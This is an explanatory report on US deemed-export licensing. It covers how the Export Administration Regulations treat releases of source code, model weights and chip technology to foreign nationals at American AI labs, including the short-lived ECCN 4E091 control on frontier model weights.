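# Deemed-export licensing records as evidence of foreign nationals' access to AI technology

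## What a deemed export is

In US export law, a deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, an engineer from India might work on a visa at an American company that makes materials for jet engines. If a colleague shows her a file of technical data, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the file stays on the company's computers and she stays in the building. If the company would need a license to send the file to a factory in India, it needs one before the colleague shows it to her.

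The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rule. BIS explains in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that the rule exists because nothing passes on design know-how as effectively as working next to someone in a laboratory or on a production floor. The company may employ the engineer without asking BIS, and needs permission only for what it shows her.

The same law applies to companies that develop AI. A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model. Someone who copies the weights of a leading model can therefore use it outside its developer's control, so outsiders want to know who has access to them. License files might help show this, since each concerns a particular person, but they leave out many releases to foreign nationals because a company applies for a license only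 when several conditions are met.

### Where the rule comes from

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civil and military applications. BIS writes and enforces the EAR and decides license applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The act covers deemed exports without using the term. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for ECRA, "export" includes both a shipment out of the country and a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

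The definition companies work with is in section 734.13 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 734*. Under paragraph (a)(2), any release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export. Under paragraph (b), the export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Some of these words have narrower meanings here than in ordinary use. "Technology" means information rather than machines, roughly what someone needs to know to develop, produce or use an item. Paragraph (a)(2) covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. An inspection or exchange counts as a "release" only if it actually reveals the technology or source code.

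### Who is a foreign person, and of which country

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. BIS uses "foreign national" as a synonym. A company is also a foreign person if it is neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the United States.

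Permanent residents and protected individuals are not foreign persons under Part 734, so passing technology to them in the United States is not an export. If the engineer receives a green card, her employer can show her the jet-engine data from that day without a deemed-export license, even though she is still an Indian citizen. BIS gave this answer in older guidance to a company whose new employee had only recently become a permanent resident. A company could in principle have a large staff born abroad, many of them still citizens of other countries, and no deemed-export licenses.

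For everyone else, the country matters because the same data may need a license for one country and not for another. When a person has ties to more than one country, BIS goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom before moving to the United States, and had kept that status, her employer would treat a release to her as an export to the United Kingdom. A Chinese citizen who later becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if he keeps his Chinese citizenship. If the facts are unclear, a company can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country has the stronger connection.

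In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned that BIS's policies could let people from countries of concern reach controlled technology, and recommended using country of birth instead. BIS asked for public comments on the idea and received 311, almost all opposed. Universities feared that foreign researchers would feel unwelcome. Companies thought that sorting employees by birthplace could break anti-discrimination and privacy laws, in the United States and abroad. Many commenters argued that people declare their loyalty by taking a new citizenship, but not by being born somewhere, and that the inspector general had offered no evidence for the change. BIS sided with them, writing in a Federal Register (2006) notice that its policy puts "declarative assertion of affiliation" ahead of geographical accidents of birth.

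BIS then wrote the policy into the regulations in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Four commenters raised problems with deemed exports, particularly how hard it is for an employer to tell whether someone has "permanent residency" in a foreign country, since other countries' immigration categories may not match American ones. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but found the issues too complex to settle in that rule. The inspector general's concern also remains, because someone who becomes Canadian may keep close ties to China, and the ordinary rule does not consider those ties.

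The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter than BIS's rule. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. BIS itself is not always careful about the difference. Its overview page, *Deemed Exports*, refers to the person's "country or countries of nationality", although paragraph (b) of its own regulation specifies the most recent one.

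### The questions a company has to answer

BIS's *Part 732* is a 29-step guide to using the EAR. Many of the steps concern goods already abroad or paperwork at the border. For a release inside the United States, the company mostly has to answer four questions, in order and largely on its own.

**Is the item subject to the EAR?** Nearly everything in the United States is, with some exclusions. Other agencies have exclusive control over some items, such as the State Department over weapons data and the Department of Energy over certain nuclear technology. The EAR also excludes published information, with some exceptions for encryption and firearms, and material that a university teaches in a catalog course. It excludes information that arises from "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national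 security restrictions. If the colleague had handed the engineer a journal article about the same jet-engine materials, the analysis would normally end here. If the item is subject to the EAR, the company goes on to the next question, because the item may still not need a license.

**How is it classified?** BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the goods, software and technology it considers sensitive enough to describe individually. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read it. The first digit gives the category, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). The letter gives the group: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) or technology (E). The remaining digits indicate the main reason for control and distinguish entries from each other. For example, 3E001 is electronics technology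 under national security controls, and 9E003, in the aerospace category, covers some jet-engine technology. In January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models, which it classifies as computer (4) technology (E).

A company may classify its own technology or ask BIS to do so. If it misclassifies the technology, it still needs a license wherever the EAR require one. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a catch-all class called EAR99. Companies can release EAR99 technology to most foreign nationals without a license, but BIS's older guidance names exceptions, including Cuban nationals and people on terrorism lists.

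Whether the company needs a license depends on that classification and the person's country. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. For most entries, the company then checks the Commerce Country Chart, which has countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the two meet means the company needs a license, unless an exception applies.

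In BIS's example for goods, an exporter wants to send Chad an item that is under national security and anti-terrorism controls. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a license. The same test applies to a deemed export, with the engineer's country in place of Chad. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) confirm that a release to a foreign person needs a license only if an export of the same technology to that person's country would need one.

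Apart from the chart, other prohibitions depend on who receives the technology and what they will do with it. BIS's FAQs give two examples involving the Entity List, a list of organizations that face special license requirements. In the first, a company wants to hire an Indian citizen who used to work for a listed Indian organization. It may do so, and needs a license only for technology on the Commerce Control List that would need one for India. In the second, the Indian citizen is on sabbatical from the listed organization and will attend a training program about technology that is not controlled for India. The company must apply for a license, because BIS regards a release to a current employee as a release to the employer.

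**Does an exception apply?** The EAR contain a number of license exceptions, each a standing permission to make certain exports under stated conditions. In the Chad example, an exception for low-value shipments does not apply because its limit for that item is $5,000, so the exporter has to check whether another one does. Exceptions can also depend on who employs a person. An archived version of BIS's *"Deemed Export" FAQs* describes an exception for encryption technology that covers many foreign employees of US companies who come to the United States to work. It would not cover an employee of a Romanian firm who works at a US company's site, because that person is not the US company's employee. Two people who work at the same site and see the same documents can therefore need different authorization.

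### Four outcomes

A proposed release to a foreign person can therefore end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example | Individual license file at BIS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not subject to the EAR | The information is public, comes from fundamental research, or belongs to another agency's rules | A published article on jet-engine materials | No |
| No license required | The EAR apply, but the classification, country and recipient trigger no license requirement | Unlisted (EAR99) technology, for a citizen of most countries | No |
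| License exception | The EAR require a license, but a standing permission covers the release | Encryption technology, for many foreign employees of US companies | No |
| License | The EAR require a license and no exception fits | Controlled jet-engine data, for an engineer whose country needs a license | Yes |

A license and a license exception both make a release lawful, but only a license creates an individual license file at BIS, whose definition of a "license" expressly excludes exceptions. A company can use an exception once it has checked the conditions itself, while a license requires an application with the person's name and papers, and a decision by BIS. BIS accepts only one foreign person per deemed-export application and sends back any that list several, so ten engineers who need licenses require ten applications.

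BIS can also receive information about releases without licensing each one. Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024), a law firm's chart, describes a general order covering the technology behind an advanced type of transistor. The order authorized releases to certain foreign employees and contractors hired by September 6, 2024, including nationals of countries under tight controls, on condition that their companies reported the releases. BIS may learn a good deal from these reports, but they are not license files.

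Foreign nationals at the same workplace can therefore differ in whether they need a license. The archived FAQs include a question from a firm with foreign employees throughout its business, two of whose divisions worked with controlled data on materials for electronics and jet engines. The firm asked whether it needed a license for every foreign employee, and BIS answered, "Probably not." The foreign engineers and technical staff in those two divisions would likely need licenses, and administrative staff probably would not. But BIS told the firm to review the job descriptions of all its foreign employees, because a technical manager or trainer in another division might also need the controlled data. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for researchers, likewise says of laboratories that being a foreign national does not by itself create a deemed export. The number of licenses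 at a company depends on what its foreign staff need to see, which countries they count as coming from and which exceptions are open to them, so it can be far lower than the number of foreign employees.

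## What counts as releasing AI technology

A foreign engineer at an AI company might read some of its training code, use its models and have a password that would let her copy their weights. She has access to all three in the ordinary sense. Under the EAR, the test is whether anyone has released technology or source code to her, and the answer differs for the code, the models and the weights.

### Release and access

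Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release can happen in two ways. A foreign person can inspect an item, visually or otherwise, in a way that reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR. Or someone can exchange technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing, in the United States or abroad, so a whiteboard conversation or an emailed file can be a release.

Technology is released to a person only when it reaches them. Suppose a company gives 200 employees permission to open a folder of chip designs, and only ten of them ever open it. The company has not released the designs to the other 190. But if a colleague explains the designs to an engineer who lacks permission to open the folder, that is a release. The regulation does not treat permission as release, though a company that cannot monitor every file may prefer to.

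Section 734.13 covers an "other transfer" as well as a release, so a company can export source code by giving a foreign person a drive that contains it, even if she never opens the drive. When BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, it added the term "access information" for things like passwords and decryption keys. Under section 734.19, a company needs authorization to pass on a password only if it knows that doing so will lead to a release that requires a license and doesn't have one. Giving an administrator a password does not in itself release everything the password protects.

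Using a product is usually not a release either. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a license, but may need one to receive technical data, instructions or source code. Even sharing an operating manual is often not a release. According to the university, a release of "use" technology normally has to include all six of its elements (operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing), though one is enough for certain military items formerly under the ITAR. By the same reasoning, a foreign engineer may run a training job on advanced AI chips in an American data center, even if her employer would need a license to ship those chips to her country.

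Stealing controlled technology can count as releasing it. Section 734.15(b) applies to any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", and requires the same authorization as an export to that person. A foreign employee who uses a stolen password to read controlled source code has released it to himself, and has broken export law if the release needed a license. Thieves don't apply to BIS for licenses, so licensing records omit the releases that outsiders might worry about most.

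### Technology, source code and object code

Only technology and source code can be the subject of a deemed export.

| Form | What it is | Example at an AI lab | Can passing it to a foreign person in the US be a deemed export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Information needed to develop, produce or use an item | Design notes for a chip | Yes |
| Source code | A program in the form people write and read | The code for a training run | Yes |
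| Object code | A program in the compiled form a computer runs | An installed application | No |

Excluding object code fits the rule's purpose of controlling know-how. A programmer can learn from source code how a program works and build something similar. Someone with only the compiled version can run it, but will usually learn much less about its design. Sending object code abroad still counts as an export, so a company may need a license to send a program overseas even if it can give the same program to a foreign employee in the United States without one. The exclusion matters less than it might seem at AI labs, because engineers write most training code in Python and run it from the source, so anyone who can run it can usually read it.

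Model weights do not fit neatly into the categories of technology, source code or object code. Giving them to a foreign employee in California can be a deemed export if they are technology or source code, but not if they are object code. Sending them to her country would be an export in any case.

BIS treated model weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). There is a reasonable case for this, since weights are information, in effect an enormous table of numbers, and nobody can operate the model or develop it further without them. But the recipient of technology normally learns something about making or using an item, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights about how to build one.

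That difficulty is the main argument for comparing weights to object code. Like a compiled program, weights are produced automatically from material people can read, in this case training code and data, and only a computer can use them. Unlike a compiled program, they contain no instructions and need a separate program to run them. The comparison to source code is the weakest, because people do not write weights and cannot read them, although developers do change a model by training its weights further, much as programmers change a program by editing its source.

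The technology view seems strongest on the wording of the EAR, because the definition is broad. BIS has also adopted this view once, but it removed 4E091 in November 2026, so no entry now in force commits it to that view.

### Published information and fundamental research

These categories matter only if the material is subject to the EAR. Published technology and software generally are not. Under section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Making it available on a public website, in an open library or at a conference that anyone interested can attend meets this definition.

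Developers of "open-weight" models post the weights for anyone to download, so the weights will generally count as published. The developers' employees can then share copies with foreign colleagues without needing export licenses. Terms that forbid users to pass the weights on could make it less clear whether they count as published. Selling access to a model does not publish its weights, however many customers it has, because customers receive only the model's answers.

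AI companies also publish research, but the fundamental research exclusion covers only technology or software that arises from the research and that the researchers intend to publish. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the exclusion no longer covers that result. For example, a lab may publish a paper about a training method and keep the code secret. A foreign researcher can then discuss the paper's contents freely, even before it comes out, but the code remains subject to the EAR.

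The exclusion also does not cover controlled technology that researchers bring in from elsewhere. If a chip manufacturer lends a lab confidential design data for a study, the data stays under its existing controls even if the lab will publish the study. This may be one reason research institutions need licenses. According to BIS, many deemed-export licenses involve people who conduct scientific research.

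### Using a model on its developer's servers

Most people who use a leading AI model send text to the developer's servers and get text back, without ever receiving the model's weights. BIS has not normally regarded this kind of service, called hosted access, as an export. Its position rests largely on two advisory opinions, which are letters applying the EAR to facts a company has described.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) replied to a company that had asked about grid and cloud computing, in which customers run their own programs on a provider's machines. BIS said that supplying computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

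BIS said the EAR would still apply to any controlled software, non-public manuals or non-public technical advice that the provider sent to users. A US provider that knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work would also need a license, even if it exported nothing.

The second opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended this reasoning from computing power to finished programs. A company had asked about online stores where customers use software on a server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and receives the processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for certain restricted encryption software used by foreign government agencies. DeButts (2014), summarizing BIS's cloud opinions, thought that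 with this one they fully explained how providers could lawfully serve customers in other countries.

A hosted AI model closely resembles the software in the 2014 opinion, because the user can use all of the program's functions without receiving a copy. But neither opinion was about AI, and BIS warned in 2009 that its answer might change if the facts did. BIS also noted in 2014 that an export of technology might still take place. That caveat matters more for a language model than for most programs of the time, because a model with access to a company's internal files may release technology by quoting confidential chip data in an answer, even if the user never gets access to the model's weights or code. Whether hosted access alone could require a license became disputed in June 2026, when BIS issued its order on two Anthropic models.

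In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position on remote access to chips, out of concern that Chinese companies were renting computing power in other countries from chips they could not import without a license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires a license to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, when the company knows they will go to a data center that serves certain customers on a large scale. These customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China.

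Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center abroad later starts to serve such a customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain one if they want to continue.

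This comes close to licensing remote access itself, but the license is still for chips, either when they move or when their use changes. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. Wiley says that position also covered hosted software, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. It is less clear how far the older opinions protected past arrangements, and Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments as contestable.

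The November rule changes little for deemed exports. It depends on where a customer company has its headquarters, while the deemed-export rule depends on an individual's citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer who works for an American lab and uses a model on an American server is not the kind of customer the November rule describes.

### What an AI lab holds today

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether an AI lab needs a license to share something depends on the Commerce Control List, not on whether the lab keeps it secret. Little of what a lab uses to train and run models is on that list.

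The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for unpublished model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the former entry, 4E091. Weights that match no other entry now fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export regulations but not on the list, so a lab can share them with most foreign nationals without a license. BIS can still send a particular company a letter requiring a license.

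Training code is source code, so showing it to a foreign employee can be a deemed export. The control list's software entries connected with AI computing, such as 4D090, cover software for developing or producing the controlled computers. Code that trains a language model only runs on those computers, so most of it probably falls into EAR99. A lab would have to check components with encryption functions separately.

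Chip technology is the main exception, and it matters because some AI companies help design the chips they use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its current controls on advanced chips in October 2022 to limit China's military modernization and surveillance, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls cover the chips and the technology for designing and making them, so a lab might seem to need a license before showing that technology to a Chinese employee.

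*§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the eCFR text of June 8, 2026, sets out the license requirements for advanced chips and related technology in paragraphs (a)(6)(i) to (iii), and paragraph (a)(6)(iv) exempts deemed exports from all of them. Under these requirements, a lab that needs a license to email a chip design to Shanghai can show the same design to a Chinese citizen in its California office without one. BIS invited comments on deemed exports when it revised the chip controls in 2023, but the exemption was still in place in June 2026. The November rule changed other parts of the section. The exemption appears to have survived, since neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions it.

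The exemption lifts only the regional stability requirements for these items, and the same technology may be controlled for other reasons. Some electronics technology under 3E001, for instance, is also under national security controls, which a lab has to check separately.

A stricter rule applies to technology for developing or producing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, which is covered by ECCN 3E905. In these transistors, used in some of the newest chips, the part that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel the current flows through. Under paragraph (a)(10) of the eCFR's section, most foreign nationals in the United States can receive this technology without a license. This exclusion does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:5 or in Group D:1, a list of countries that raise national security concerns. China is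 in both groups.

### Five people at one lab

Suppose five Chinese citizens work at the same American AI lab, four on work visas and one with a green card.

When a Chinese national at a US lab reads the lab's unpublished training code, the lab releases source code to her and so makes a deemed export to China. The code is probably EAR99, so the lab probably needs no license, and BIS would then have no license file about her. The lab might need a license if she were on leave from a university on the Entity List, because the release would then count as a release to the university.

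If a systems administrator could copy the weights of a lab's best model but never has, nobody has released them to him. BIS considered a similar case in a 2011 advisory opinion about foreign IT administrators at a cloud provider, who could access controlled technology that customers had stored there. It concluded that the provider did not need deemed-export licenses for them. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, cautioned that BIS's cloud opinions covered a limited range of scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the customer. The lawyer Burns (2011) pointed out that the problem went beyond cloud computing, because foreign administrators of ordinary internet servers could also use monitoring tools to see controlled data in transit.

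The 2011 opinion would give an AI lab only limited reassurance. A cloud provider stores its customers' technology, and BIS had already decided in 2009 that the provider was not the exporter when customers exported their data. An AI lab owns its weights, so it could not pass the responsibility to a customer if the administrator did receive a copy. At present, however, releasing EAR99 weights to him would ordinarily need no license, so the lab might have no license for the employee whom outsiders would most like to know about.

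A third employee works on the lab's products and only queries the model through an internal interface. She may use it more than anyone else at the lab, and may have a version that the public cannot use. Under the reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 opinions, she receives a service, and neither weights nor source code reach her. The lab would still have to consider what else the interface can show her, because internal versions of a model may be able to search the company's documents and code. Any controlled information that appears in an answer could be a release, just as if a colleague had sent it.

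The fourth works with an outside manufacturer on a new AI chip, and he is the only one of the five who is likely to need a license. The lab and the manufacturer release technology to him every time they discuss the design in detail. If the chip uses an older type of transistor, the exemption in section 742.6 may cover him, unless some of the technology is under other controls. If it uses gate-all-around transistors, the lab has to determine whether he sees technology for developing or producing such chips. Someone who works on the chip's physical layout might well see such technology, but someone who only decides how much memory it should have might not.

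Whether a Chinese engineer needs an individual license to see this technology may depend on when he was hired. BIS's general order for the technology may cover him if he was already employed by September 6, 2024, but he would need an individual license if he was hired in 2025 to do the same work. An Indian colleague would not need a license under this provision, because India is in neither Country Group D:1 nor D:5.

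The fifth employee, who has a green card, is not a foreign person under the EAR, so she could do any of these jobs without a deemed-export license. But if she flew to Shanghai with the chip designs on her laptop, that would be an export to China and would need a license under the same rules as any other shipment of those designs.

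## The 2025 classification for frontier model weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, an alert from the law firm Steptoe, describes the entry's requirements as the first export controls on model weights.

Entry 4E091 required a license to send frontier model weights to any country, including close allies. Even if BIS had enforced this requirement, it would have produced few licensing records about foreign engineers at American labs, because BIS exempted most of those engineers.

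### Why BIS controlled weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train a leading model. The part on weights dealt with models that were already trained. BIS feared that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and that hostile governments could use them for cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

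BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are harder to protect. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and competitors can sometimes work them out. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more, but a thief who copies them can skip that work. Having a copy of the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests.

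A leak would also be very hard to reverse. Anyone can copy weights with ordinary computer equipment and send them anywhere, so BIS considered the risks from "even one case of diversion" extreme.

BIS accepted that American developers might need to store weights abroad to serve customers there, and it placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces. It aimed to control where copies of the weights went while letting people around the world continue to use the models on their developers' servers.

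### Counting operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". It did not cover training code, architecture or data, so an engineer could read all of a lab's code without receiving anything classified under 4E091.

Operations are the mathematical steps of training, including any later training such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose. The work of collecting and selecting the training data does not count. BIS illustrated the count with a very simple model, a single layer with *N* parameters:

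- To process one piece of data, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2*N* operations.
- The training algorithm then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes another 4*N* operations.
- Each piece of data therefore takes 6*N* operations, and a dataset with *D* pieces takes 6*ND*.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for many large language models, where *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model processes in training. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^26 to train on 50 trillion, which is above it.

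Developers also use one model to write training data for another. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS required the developer to add the operations that the other model used to write the data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

Suppose a lab trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps its weights private. It then trains a smaller model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on data generated by the large one. Under the rule, the smaller model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers it. The large model stays below the threshold, so the lab could send its weights abroad more freely than the smaller model's.

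BIS presumably wanted to stop developers from passing a large model's abilities to a small one that the controls didn't cover. But the rule meant that nobody could classify a model from its own training run alone. An outsider would have had to know where the model's training data came from, which labs rarely disclose in detail.

### Published models and the moving threshold

The entry excluded published weights, consistent with the general exclusion for published technology. When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It had concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. For example, small research groups use open weights to study safety, and small companies use them to build products such as translation tools.

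People who download an open-weight model often train it further and keep the result private. BIS kept the new weights outside 4E091 if the further training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The cross-reference in the text leaves some doubt about which training operations the 25 percent refers to. The natural reading is those used to train the original model, and BIS worded a similar condition for data centers that way in the same rule.

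For example, a company might download a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, so the higher fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 applies. If the company adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the total of 1.04 × 10^26 exceeds the general threshold, but the weights remain outside 4E091. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the company could add a quarter of that, or 5 × 10^25.

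The introduction to the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the legally binding figure is 2.5 × 10^25, which appears later in the document in the amended regulation. The introduction and the regulation also differ on the clause about employees, and that difference matters more.

BIS also excluded closed models that were no more advanced than what anyone could download. To apply this exclusion, a developer had to find the most capable published model on a range of common benchmarks. The developer then needed an estimate of how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If training its own model had taken fewer operations than that, 4E091 did not cover it. A company could rely on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

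The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved. If matching the best of them had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no license under 4E091. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. But the test compared only training operations, so a lab with secret, more efficient training methods might have used 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model much better than any published one, and 4E091 would not have covered it.

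### How well compute measures capability

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Research supported this, finding that models with the same architecture generally perform better when developers train them with more computing power. The number is also practical because developers set a computing budget before training and can tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

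The weakness of a threshold based on computing power is that developers keep getting better results from the same computing power. In January 2025 BIS expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It considered controls on smaller models pointless because companies already stored such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

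BIS observed that secret improvements in training methods had let the developers of closed models get more advanced capabilities from the same computing power. With enough of these improvements, a lab could have used fewer than 10^26 operations to build a model as dangerous as those BIS had in mind. 4E091 would not have covered that model unless the special rule on data generated by other models brought its total above the threshold.

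Outsiders would also have had trouble applying the threshold, since developers often keep the number of training operations secret. Someone who overestimated that number could have assumed a model fell under 4E091 when it did not, and then mistaken the absence of licenses for evidence of a violation.

### The worldwide license requirement

Under section 742.6(a)(13), the main license requirement for 4E091, a company needed a license to export these weights to any destination, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. BIS did not use the Commerce Country Chart for this requirement.

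A new "foreign direct product" rule extended the requirement to the weights of models trained abroad at facilities that used certain controlled chips or computers. BIS argued that companies could not train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

The requirement was less strict for a list of allied countries and territories: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presumptively deny an application if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside these places. Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list.

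BIS was less clear about how it would review applications for recipients from listed places. In the rule's introduction, it announced a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights in one passage and a presumption of approval for listed destinations in another. The regulation itself contains only a presumption of denial, which applies to recipients from unlisted places.

Companies from the listed places would often not have needed to apply for a license, because BIS created License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), the only license exception available for 4E091. A company could use it to send weights to a recipient headquartered in a listed place, even if the recipient would store them in another country. The exception did not cover Macau or the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5.

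The recipient had to store the weights in a facility that met detailed security conditions. It had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, and monitor how much information could leave through each connection to those machines. If an attacker could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the recipient had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-secured interface.

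The operator also needed a plan to vet everyone with access to the facility or its systems. The plan had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List. People who had worked for companies headquartered in those places needed extra checks on their continuing ties.

These checks come closer than a deemed-export license to what outsiders want to know, because they concern a person's work history and loyalties, while the license requirement depends on citizenship or permanent residency. But the checks applied only when someone used License Exception AIA to send weights, and they did not cover a lab's own staff in the United States. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the security conditions, but BIS had said well before then that it would not enforce the rule.

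### The exclusion for employees

Under the last sentence of section 742.6(a)(13), the worldwide license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of entities with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in one of the listed places. Without this exclusion, a US lab would have needed authorization for nearly every foreign national who received its most advanced weights, including British and Canadian engineers. The requirement also did not apply to deemed re-exports, which are releases abroad to someone from a third country.

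Because the United States was on the list, the exclusion covered permanent staff at American AI labs regardless of citizenship. A lab would not have needed a license under this requirement to give its weights to a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff in California, but an application to send the same weights to a company in Shanghai would have faced a presumption of denial.

The introduction to the rule describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering all "persons employed by" such entities, which suggests that temporary staff were exempt too. The regulation itself uses a narrower term, taken from section 734.20(d)(2), an older definition in the EAR. That definition can include some long-term contract workers as well as permanent staff, so not every contractor still needed a license.

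The license requirement would usually still have applied to freelancers and consultants on short contracts, and to visitors not employed by any qualifying organization, such as a doctoral student on an unpaid research visit. Interns and other staff on short fixed terms probably also fell outside the definition of a permanent regular employee.

Whether releasing weights to outside firms' staff required a license is less obvious. The employer only had to be an entity from a listed place, and BIS did not say it had to be the company that released the weights. On a literal reading, an American lab could have released its weights without a license to a permanent employee of a British auditing firm or a researcher on the permanent staff of a Canadian university.

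The exclusion depended on where the employer was headquartered, so it did not cover staff of companies from unlisted countries. A Swiss AI company that trained a model above the threshold would have needed a license to give the weights to a French engineer at its California office, because Switzerland was not on the list, even though France was. The engineer's American colleagues could have received the weights without a license because they were not foreign persons.

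The exclusion was harder to apply to an American subsidiary of a foreign company. It required a qualifying headquarters *or* a qualifying ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary with its own headquarters in California might have met the wording. But elsewhere in the rule, BIS warned cloud providers that if an American subsidiary of a company from an unlisted place trained a 4E091 model on their machines, there was a substantial risk that the weights would go to the parent company abroad. BIS might therefore have rejected the literal reading, but it never had to decide.

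| Person who receives the weights in the United States | Relationship to an employer | License under the worldwide requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen | Permanent employee of an American lab | No |
| Chinese citizen | Permanent employee of a British auditing firm, on assignment at the lab | Probably not |
| Chinese citizen | Doctoral student on an unpaid visit to the lab | Yes |
| Indian citizen | Freelance consultant on a three-month contract with the lab | Yes |
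| French citizen | Permanent employee at a Swiss AI company's California office | Yes |

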